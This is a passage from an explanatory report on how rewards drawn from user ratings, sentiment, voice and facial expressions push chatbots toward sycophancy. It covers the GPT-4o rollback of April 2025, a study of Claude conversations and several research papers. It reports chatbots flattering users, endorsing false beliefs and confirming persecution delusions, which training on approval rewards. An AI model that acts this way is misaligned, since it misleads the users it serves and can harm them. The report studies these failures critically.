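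The penalty for drifting slows these changes but doesn't correct their direction, so weakening it lets training move the model further towards whatever the reward favours. At a weight of 3, where the reward favours flattery, halving β to 0.1 raises the flattering share from 53% to 83%, and doubling it to 0.4 lowers the share to 35%. At a weight of 1, where the reward favours honesty, halving β cuts the flattering share from 5% to 1%.

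The starting model also matters. If it had flattered this user only 1% of the time, a weight of 3 would raise that to 4%. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that a model has little room to become more sycophantic if it is already confident in its answer, whatever the user thinks.

In Meta's experiment, goodbyes became more common with each increase in the weight on hearts, but there was no sudden jump. One likely reason is that a real assistant receives millions of prompts, while the business plan example has a single prompt with two possible answers. Each prompt has its own tipping point, so the average can rise smoothly while the answers to particular prompts flip. A developer who watches only the average may miss these flips.

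### Why raters favour agreement

The example assumes that users like flattery more than honesty. The best-known early source of evidence for this is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. They found sycophancy in several commercial chatbots and looked for its origin in existing data on human preferences. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues note that this held after the 2023 analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Both human raters and reward models sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic answer over a correct one.

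Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer a reply that agrees with a user's mistaken belief over one that corrects it. The agreeing reply may feel kinder and more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the belief. Or the rater may share the belief and think the correction is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* examines a separate source of bias, shifts in the rater's state.

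If shared mistakes are an important cause, it should matter who does the rating. Someone who wrote a business plan is certainly optimistic about it, but an annotator who reads it may not be. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on independent ratings. Thumbs-up data from a live product comes almost entirely from users rating responses to their own prompts. The conjecture is plausible, but Shapira and colleagues haven't tested it.

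If raters prefer agreement, the reward model can provably learn that preference. The proof considers all the pairs in which one reply endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, P is the probability that a rater picks the endorsement, and the log-odds are log(P/(1 − P)). If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, it will score endorsements higher on average when the average log-odds across the pairs are positive, and lower when they are negative. This still holds when the fit is imperfect, as long as the bias is large compared with the error.

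A reward model can favour correction even when raters prefer endorsement in most pairs. Suppose they pick endorsement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the endorsement is outrageous. The one strong rejection offsets the nine mild preferences, so the average log-odds come to about −0.02 and the reward model scores correction very slightly higher on average. Raters who fail to notice the worst flattery therefore remove an important protection.

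### Whether training makes it worse

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models tend to be more sycophantic. Other researchers have seen sycophancy increase after preference training. But Shapira and colleagues point out that most of this evidence is observational, and often can't separate the effect of a biased reward from that of the training method.

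They tried to separate the two with factual questions. They either added a sign that the user held a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge a first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than those that corrected it. This happened slightly more often with the "Are you sure?" challenge.

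Next they had a model draft several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, as Chai does. As the number of drafts increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and fell on the others. They had measured the rewards on a different model's replies, so those measurements predicted how sycophancy would change in new replies. A model trained with full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

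This is good evidence that the reward determines whether optimisation increases or reduces sycophancy. It also shows that RLHF doesn't inherently produce sycophancy, because more optimisation moved responses towards the truth on 60–70% of the prompts. However, Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief as sycophancy, while others include excessive praise, emotional validation and moral endorsement. A question about a business plan or a quarrel often has no correct answer to check against, and flattery may be harder for a reward model to detect there. The public reward models may also differ from the ones companies use.

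Shapira and colleagues prove that average rewards can mislead a developer in another way. Suppose agreeing and correcting replies are equally common at first, and every correction has a reward of 0.6. Most agreeing replies have a reward of 0.3, but one in twenty is especially charming and has a reward of 1.4. The average for agreement is about 0.36, well below the average for correction. With light training, at a β of 1, the share of agreement falls from 50% to 45%. With harder training, at a β of 0.2, it rises to 75%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare charming replies. A company could test a lightly trained version, see sycophancy fall, and then increase it by training harder on the same reward.

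### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how the model uncritically praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

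As well as complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. In each case it went along with what the user already felt, whether the feeling was positive or negative.

OpenAI published its fullest account on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of both user feedback and what ChatGPT remembers about a person from earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. It also believes that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable replies.

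The business-plan example shows how two changes that each look tolerable could together make the model much more sycophantic. With a weight of 1 on thumbs-up, 5% of answers are flattering. Either doubling that weight or halving the main reward raises the share to 20%, and doing both raises it to 53%. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. OpenAI doesn't describe the most informative test, which would be retraining the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the two versions. The account is credible because the company knows what it changed and was admitting a mistake, but it doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

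### Why the checks failed

OpenAI put each new model through four kinds of check. Automated evaluations measured skills such as mathematics and coding, along with chat performance and personality, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, so they weren't aimed at flattery of ordinary users. Small A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and seemed to show that people liked the new model. The only remaining check that might catch sycophancy was hands-on testing by staff, which the company informally called "vibe checks".

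According to OpenAI, some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company launched the model despite these doubts because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

The favourable A/B test and the later complaints may be consistent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the most vocal users hated the update, but vocal users aren't a random sample. Perhaps most people liked the new replies, at least for a few days. If so, the test measured approval correctly, and the mistake was to take approval as a sign that the model was good for its users.

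OpenAI spent the first two days watching early use and feedback. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the worst effects. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

It gave its first explanation on 29 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, and would revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised features that would let users adjust ChatGPT's behaviour. The account of 2 May added changes to the release process:

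- OpenAI would treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- In some cases it would let volunteers try a model before its release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence addresses the decision that went wrong in April. Using long-term satisfaction as a reward is a more doubtful remedy. It would help with users who come to regret a flattering answer, if OpenAI asks them late enough, but not with users who never find out that the answer was bad.

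### What later reporting added

In November 2025 Hill and Valentino-DeVries published a longer account of the decision in the *New York Times*, having interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the April update and used scores on intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. Four employees said that in the A/B tests users preferred the replies of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. By then OpenAI treated the rate at which users returned daily or weekly as an important measure of ChatGPT's success.

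A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the hands-on check. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, but OpenAI released HH anyway.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but didn't record it as a formal test result, and OpenAI admitted it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI wrote its account within a week and had a reputation to protect. Some of the newspaper's sources were anonymous, and had reason to emphasise that they were right. But several employees gave similar accounts,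 which make the launch look more like a decision to prioritise the numbers than an oversight.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI afterwards examined what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's public conclusion was less firm, and neither conclusion came with published data. OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy and sped up that work. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

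ChatGPT was still sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI had restored a version from late March called GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote had made the model too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users found it cold and missed GPT-4o.

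Altman's remark also complicates the explanation, because if GG was already sycophantic, the thumbs signal that OpenAI added in April can't be the whole cause. Earlier training may have used other evidence of what users liked. OpenAI's statement of 29 April describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models. Online notes on a *Wall Street Journal* article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, quote people involved in the training as saying that GPT-4o learned from users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Versions that relied heavily on these signals reportedly did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. If that is right, the training made the answers more popular but not much better. The quotation is second-hand, though, and needs confirmation.

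### What users of Claude approve of

The ChatGPT case involves one update and a company's explanation of it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used data from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to examine whether people generally give good ratings to conversations that may harm them. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Sharma had also led the 2023 research on sycophancy.

They studied what they call disempowerment. By their definition, a conversation disempowers people if it leaves them with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these. The potential for reality distortion, for example, is severe when the chatbot confirms a delusion or presents fabricated information. The potential for the other two is severe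 when a user systematically hands over moral judgements, or decisions across many parts of life.

The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. No person read the conversations. In a separate check against human labels, more than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of the human label. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that often confused mild with moderate could still meet it.

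Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development.

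Reality distortion arose most often through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright fabrication. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The users then brought more elaborate suspicions, often over 30 to 50 exchanges. Most users in the reality distortion cases asked for validation and built on it, and few tested the claims against other evidence.

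For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample, more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment potential, and the pattern was consistent across subjects. The difference is therefore unlikely to arise only because personal conversations get better ratings than coding sessions, where a program that doesn't run brings an immediate thumbs-down.

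The pattern partly reversed when transcripts showed signs of actual harm. Users who had sent a partner or relative messages drafted by Claude sometimes came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements received substantially fewer thumbs-up than the baseline, but those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief still received more. Most of these users kept believing what Claude had confirmed, even when they had ended relationships or lost money because of it.

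The reversal is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers often recognised a distorted action by the user's expression of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Ratings can warn a company about harm that users notice, but users who have been successfully deceived are still satisfied. If a person sends the drafted message, loses a friend and never reopens the chat, her original thumbs-up also stays in the data.

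Sharma and colleagues state several limits. The rating applies to a whole conversation, so it can't show which reply the user liked. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who choose to rate don't represent all users, and the study covers only Claude, one conversation at a time. Part of the result may also arise simply because people who look for agreement and get it are in a good mood when they rate. That would weaken the idea that users prefer harmful conversations as such, but it would do little to make their ratings safer as a reward, since training would reinforce whatever correlates with high ratings, regardless of the cause.

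The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also grew over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matched the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or complaints about errors may have become a smaller part of the feedback as the models made fewer simple errors. In either case, a company that trained on each month's ratings would learn from a changing mix of people and problems.

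### Whether a company's reward model shares the preference

High ratings do damage only if they influence training, and a company can build other criteria into its reward model. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations in which a poor reply could easily disempower the user, drew 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had another model judge which replies disempowered the user. Then they took larger and larger groups of replies and selected the one in each group that the reward model scored highest.

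Stronger selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The reward model didn't discourage these replies, but it didn't favour them as strongly as users' raw ratings would suggest either, so the rest of its training seems to have offset some of the ratings' bias. The average may also hide opposite effects on different prompts, as one would expect from Shapira and colleagues' results, and the researchers found individual cases in which the reward model preferred the disempowering reply.

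One of those cases shows how hard the judgement is. A tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five o'clock asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply tells her to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice, adds that she knows her situation best, and asks what sounds more doable. The reward model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139, and the researchers' grader counted the first as disempowering. Many people would also prefer the first reply, since the user was hungry and had asked for a decision. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was noisy and sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best", and they say the true effect may therefore be smaller than the one they measured. The noise also means that some of the replies they counted as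 disempowering may have served the user well.

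## Sentiment and tone of voice as reward

Few users rate a chatbot's replies, but users who continue the conversation respond to each reply with another message. A developer can score that message for positive or negative sentiment and use the score as the reward for the previous reply, so nearly every reply receives a reward.

### From a message or a voice clip to a number

The score comes from a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to label new ones. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used a classifier that other researchers had trained to predict the emojis in tweets. For each message, it gives a probability for each of 64 emojis. The team gave happier emojis higher weights, then multiplied each emoji's probability by its weight and added the results to get the score.

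Suppose there are only three emojis: a smile with a weight of 1, a shrug with 0 and an angry face with −1. If the classifier gives a message probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the message scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The classifier did well on tests of sarcasm, so "oh great, thanks a lot" won't necessarily count as gratitude.

A voice clip contains more evidence but needs an extra step. Hume AI, which sells software for measuring expression, converts a recording into scores on many dimensions of emotional expression. A customer then supplies labelled recordings, such as support calls marked good or bad, and a second model learns to predict the labels. Hume reports that using the voice to classify the quality of one firm's calls led to 2.8 times fewer errors than using language alone. A developer could use such predictions as a reward, but the reward would include the errors of both models and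 depend on the disputed assumption that expressions reveal feelings.

### How a true answer loses

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord has to return her deposit. He doesn't, because she moved out early. If the chatbot tells her so, she writes "Well, that's my month ruined." It then helps her rework her budget, and by her third message she is grateful. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that he must pay, she writes "Oh thank goodness!" and asks how to claim, then gets slightly irritated with the form. A classifier might score her three messages like this:

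| Answer | First message | Second | Third | Sum of all three | Sum with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| False | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If a developer credits each reply only with the next message, the false answer gets the higher reward. Adding up all three messages gives the true answer a slightly higher reward, but then the answer also gets credit for the later help with the budget. Developers commonly compromise by discounting later messages. If each message here counts half as much as the one before it, the false answer again gets the higher reward.

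A week later the landlord refuses to pay, and the tenant comes back furious. Her angry message would lower the score of the reply just before it, which might be a harmless greeting. The false answer keeps its high score unless the system connects the two conversations.

Moods unrelated to the chatbot cause a similar problem. A man who has just lost his job will probably write unhappy messages however good the replies are. Developers can reward improvement in mood instead. Jaques and colleagues, for example, included a reward for conversations whose happiest point came after their unhappiest. In principle, though, a chatbot could earn that reward by upsetting the user first.

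### An early test with real users

Jaques and colleagues, then at MIT, put more than 40 chatbots on a website and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They computed seven rewards from these pairs and weighted each between 12% and 16%. Two were the sentiment rewards described above. The others were the number of times the user typed "ha", the number of words the user wrote, the length of the conversation, how close the reply was in meaning to the user's message, and whether the chatbot asked a question.

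The team trained new chatbots on the stored conversations rather than on live users, so they could check a chatbot's behaviour before anyone used it. The method, Q-learning, estimates how much reward will follow each possible next word and favours words with high estimates. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words and little data, many estimates are badly wrong, and the highest tends to be too high. The team therefore made several estimates with random parts of the network switched off and used the lowest. They also penalised the chatbot for moving away from the language model it started as, much as RLHF does.

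Without the penalty, a chatbot learned to ask a question every turn and always use the maximum length, in sentences such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, chatbots wrote plausible English and became more polite, cheerful and supportive. The researchers counted phrases such as "you're right" and "that's a good idea" as supportive, so some of this support may have been agreement.

The researchers then recruited 90 crowd workers to talk to the chatbots and rate them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The table shows some of the chatbots that the team trained on a single reward.

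| Reward | Quality (out of 7) | Total of five ratings (out of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 2.47 | 15.40 |
| Asking questions | 2.29 | 14.71 |
| Conversation length | 2.20 | 13.57 |
| Users' upvotes and downvotes | 2.14 | 13.00 |
| User's laughter | 1.96 | 12.98 |

Jaques and colleagues conclude that sentiment was the most promising signal and that implicit signals work better than explicit votes. The ranking is uncertain because the quality scores have overlapping margins of error of about 0.3 to 0.4. Explicit votes were also at a disadvantage because users had cast so few.

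According to a footnote, the trained chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions than the model they started from, but people didn't rate their quality any higher. The researchers think their rewards left out much of what makes a conversation good. These were small models that could barely hold a conversation, so the ratings are weak evidence about today's chatbots. But the experiment used human ratings to check whether higher reward meant better conversation, while much later work on emotional rewards relies on simulated users.

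### Rewards from simulated feelings

Real conversations are slow to collect, and a half-trained chatbot can hurt the people who talk to it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, avoided both problems by having one language model play the user while another learned to comfort it. The team works at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Its simulated users each have a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. Training repeats these steps:

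1. The simulated user opens one of 500 conversations about matters such as stress over studying or a quarrel.
2. The chatbot replies.
3. The simulated user reasons about how the reply made it feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes its next message.
4. The conversation continues until the user's emotional goal is met, the score falls to zero or ten turns have passed.
5. The final score, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the whole conversation.

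Giving the whole conversation a single reward partly solves the tenant's problem, because a painful answer is not penalised if the user feels better by the end. But that reward still doesn't account for what the tenant discovers the following week.

The researchers trained the chatbot with one of two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes replies more likely when they lead to more reward than expected, and limits how much each update changes the chatbot. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several attempts at the same task and favours the better ones. Some versions of the chatbot also had to write out private reasoning before each reply.

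The starting model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, scored 13.3 out of 100 on a benchmark of simulated emotional conversations. Training with PPO and private reasoning raised its score to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training with GRPO and reasoning gave 72.0. The best model lost little on tests of mathematics and following instructions, and gained slightly on coding. It improved less in everyday small talk, from 37.8 to 62.1, compared with Gemini's 83.3.

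Not every version trained well. With PPO but no private reasoning, the scores suffered what Wang and colleagues call a "catastrophic collapse" during training. Models without the reasoning step also tended to settle on stock lines such as "You're not alone". The researchers then tried a harder simulated user, who revealed less and accepted fewer of the chatbot's approaches. They expected this to demand greater skill, but it produced worse chatbots, even when the harder users did the testing:

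| Simulated users in PPO training | Private reasoning | Score with ordinary users | Score with harder users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harder | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Harder | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model rarely pleases a demanding user, so it gets too little feedback to learn from. This makes sense, but it is a problem for making simulations more realistic, because many real people are reserved and reject advice.

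### Whether simulated happiness tracks real happiness

"Verifiable" is a loose description of the "Verifiable Emotion Rewards" in RLVER's full title. In mathematics, a program can check an answer against the correct one. In RLVER, a language model produces the emotion score by reasoning about a fictional person, so there are no real feelings to check the score against. It is useful that people can inspect the reasoning steps, but the score can be wrong even when the reasons given for it are clear.

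Wang and colleagues point to evidence that the scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy. This supports using the scores to compare existing chatbots, but it is weaker support for training on them, because Goodhart's law applies once the score becomes the target. The same model, DeepSeek-V3, also simulated the users in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from adapting to DeepSeek-V3.

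The researchers argue that the chatbot learned genuine empathy rather than tricks, and show that longer replies don't explain its scores. They also found that praise and "deep empathy" became much more common. But their definition of deep empathy includes agreeing with the client's view through self-disclosure and telling a personal story, which a chatbot would have to invent, so some of the increase could be agreement or fabrication.

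A later comparison suggests that the near-sixfold gain may be specific to one model and one benchmark. In *EmoLLM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied several training methods to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and tested them with their own simulated users. In emotional conversations, the model's success rate was 88.7% before training, 91.1% after RLVER's training and 92.1% after their own. This doesn't refute the original result, because the newer model had little room to improve and a success rate isn't the same measure as an emotion score.

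EmoLLM's training also changes the reward, which depends partly on a judge model's scores. After each reply, EmoLLM predicts how the user's needs, emotions and view of the situation will change, and the judge scores whether that prediction is plausible. The judge also scores whether the reply is factually reliable, so a comforting falsehood should lose points. Another part of the reward still depends on how the user's emotions are predicted to change over the conversation.

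The model can predict several steps ahead, which bears on the tenant's problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that looking *n* steps ahead leaves an error of at most

γⁿ R / (1 − γ),

where R is the largest possible reward in either direction and γ is the discount applied at each step. With R at 1 and γ at 0.9, the limit falls from 9 at one step to about 3.5 at ten. The proof ignores mistakes in the predictions, which build up with each step, so in practice the researchers look only a short way ahead. The landlord's refusal a week later would probably still be out of range.

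To better test whether simulated happiness tracks real happiness, people could talk to versions of these models from before and after training without knowing which was which. Following up with them some weeks later would improve the test further.

### Hume AI's claim to optimise for happiness

Hume AI makes the clearest commercial claim to reward happiness. The company wrote on its 2024 product page for the Empathic Voice Interface, a voice assistant, that the system learns from users' reactions "by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". Hume AI's *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface* repeats the claim and adds that the training data came from millions of human interactions.

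Neither page explains how a reaction becomes a reward, how often the model changes, or whether users end up happier. Contrary Research, in an investor's profile of the company, calls the method "reinforcement learning from human expression", but the name isn't evidence that the method works. Hume describes some features more concretely. The assistant uses tone of voice to judge when a person has finished speaking, and adjusts its words and tone to the person's expression. A product can do all this without learning from anyone's happiness, so these features don't confirm that Hume's assistant does.

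In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?* (2022), Hume AI co-founder Alan Cowen asked readers to imagine a feed that treats anger as a sign that something is wrong rather than as engagement. At the launch of the company's voice assistant, he called ratings superficial and error-prone, and proposed learning from "proxies of human happiness". The company traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who held that emotions drive choice and well-being.

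Facebook's experience supports the first part of this argument. If an angry reaction had counted as −1 point instead of 5, post B in the earlier example would have scored 10 points instead of 130 and ranked below post A. Cowen also argues that large neural networks already pick up emotional cues from their data, in ways that people have little insight into or control over. Measuring expression openly would at least let a company see what it was rewarding.

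The case for preferring tone of voice to ratings is much weaker. A person who enjoys hearing that her business plan is brilliant will probably sound happy and tap the thumbs-up, so both signals reward the flattery. Cowen asks whether technology could make people happier "in the long run", but tone of voice shows at most how someone feels during the call.

Hume has responded to ethical concerns with the Hume Initiative, which it describes as a companion nonprofit. The Initiative brings together AI researchers, ethicists, social scientists and legal scholars to write guidelines for empathic AI. Guidelines can rule out uses such as deliberately distressing people to hold their attention. But a developer could follow them in good faith and still train a model on a proxy that favours comforting but false answers.

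Cowen acknowledges that many people distrust the whole field. He finds it understandable that they fear emotion technology will spread misinformation, deepen polarisation and harm mental health, given that the industry has put engagement first. In *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI* (2024), a software blogger describes feeling "dread" on first seeing Hume's product, because emotion is so central to being human. The blogger felt this even though a friend had a good impression of the people at Hume. This is one person's reaction, and it doesn't show whether the training works.

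In January 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to license Hume's technology and hire Cowen and several of Hume's top engineers, according to a Wired report cited in PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*. Hume carried on under a new chief executive, Andrew Ettinger. The licence is non-exclusive, as TechIntelPro's *Hume AI Names Andrew Ettinger CEO, Expands Partnerships* (2026) notes, so Hume can offer the technology to others too.

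On its 2026 home page, Hume AI presents itself mainly as a company that measures how well voice systems converse, and says that five of seven leading AI laboratories trust it. A laboratory that buys an emotion score could also use it to train its models, but Hume doesn't say on the page whether any of the five do.

### What happens when warmth is the goal

Sentiment rewards tend to make chatbots warmer, as the MIT experiment and Meta's hearts both showed. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of warmth on its own in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. They did not use anyone's feelings as a reward, so the study is evidence about warmth as a goal and only indirectly about affect-based rewards.

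The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly while keeping its meaning and accuracy. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested the original and warm versions on questions with checkable answers, covering medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In some tests they added a remark about the user's feelings, a false belief, or both.

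| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse cases, since the average on plain questions is 7.4 points. The effect is still large because the original models made few errors on some tasks. On average, the error rate rose by 60% relative to its original level. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. In one example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user suggests that Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model's reply rejects this, while the warm model's reply invites the user to explore "this intriguing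 piece of history together" and cites declassified documents.

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies, which were direct and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Shorter replies weren't the main cause either, because the warm models' error rates were still 7.0 points higher than the originals' after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

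These controls make it likely that something in the warm style caused the errors, but it is less clear which part. The researchers counted validating language as part of warmth, along with empathy and informality, and validation is already close to agreement. A model that learned to be kind without validating might make fewer errors, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm increases errors.

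An affect-based reward could be worse than imitation because it can favour agreement directly. It could also be better if the developer rewards accuracy too, as EmoLLM does. Ordinary capability tests may not show which has happened. Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests about as often. RLVER's steady scores in mathematics and coding therefore give little assurance that its chatbot would correct a sad user's mistake.

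## Faces, heartbeats and brain signals as reward

A camera, a pulse sensor or a cap of electrodes can take readings many times a second, even when the user isn't writing or speaking. Researchers have used such readings to train machines, mostly simulated robots, vehicles and game characters.

### Three ways to use a reading

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a cup and the person watching it frowns. A developer can feed the frown into the robot's learning in three ways:

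- **As a reward.** The frown counts as, say, −1, and the robot learns to avoid frowns.
- **As a value estimate,** which is a forecast of how much reward is still to come. The reward itself is something else, such as whether the cup arrives safely. The frown lowers the forecast, so the robot can change course before anything breaks.
- **As a weight on stored experience.** Many learning programs store past attempts and practise on them again. The frown affects how often the program returns to this attempt.

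A reading such as a frown becomes the goal itself only when it is used as the reward. A robot that uses frowns to predict whether people will get their cups can learn to ignore them if frowning people usually do. If the frown determines the reward, the robot is penalised even when the person was frowning about her tax return.

### Faces

Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, treated the user's facial expressions as an estimate of value. Their program had to choose a grip for each simulated object in a series, a task inspired by prosthetic arms. When it misbehaved, the user pressed a button that gave a reward of −5 and sent it back to the start. A webcam tracked 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth, and the program learned which expressions tended to come before a button press.

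The hardest test used a new object in every round. Over 15 rounds, the user pressed the button 137 times on average with the face-reading program, compared with 624 times with a program that had no access to the user's face. The face-reading program had learned to keep switching grips until the user looked pleased, and to move forward only after that.

This comparison favours the face-reading program, because the other program received only an identifying label for each object and could not apply what it learned about one object to the next. When there were only two grips to choose from, the other program did better. All the data came from one well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible.

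The museum visitors who trained a program to play Mario were more like ordinary users. Li and colleagues kept data from 498 of them and trained a neural network to tell, from two seconds of video, whether a visitor was pressing the key for good moves or the key for bad ones. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| What visitors experienced | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|
| Training with keys only | 66% |
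| Being told that their faces would count too | 70% |
| Seeing a leaderboard of family or friends | 73% |
| Both | 78% |

Accuracy therefore depends partly on how expressive people are. Someone working alone at a laptop is probably harder to read than any of these visitors.

Li and colleagues then replayed the recorded sessions with the network's guesses in place of the keypresses, and report that a program could learn from the guesses alone. But the network judged only moments when a visitor had pressed a key, so it never had to distinguish reactions to Mario from other expressions. The researchers didn't think the method was ready for live use in such settings, since a person may smile for many unrelated reasons.

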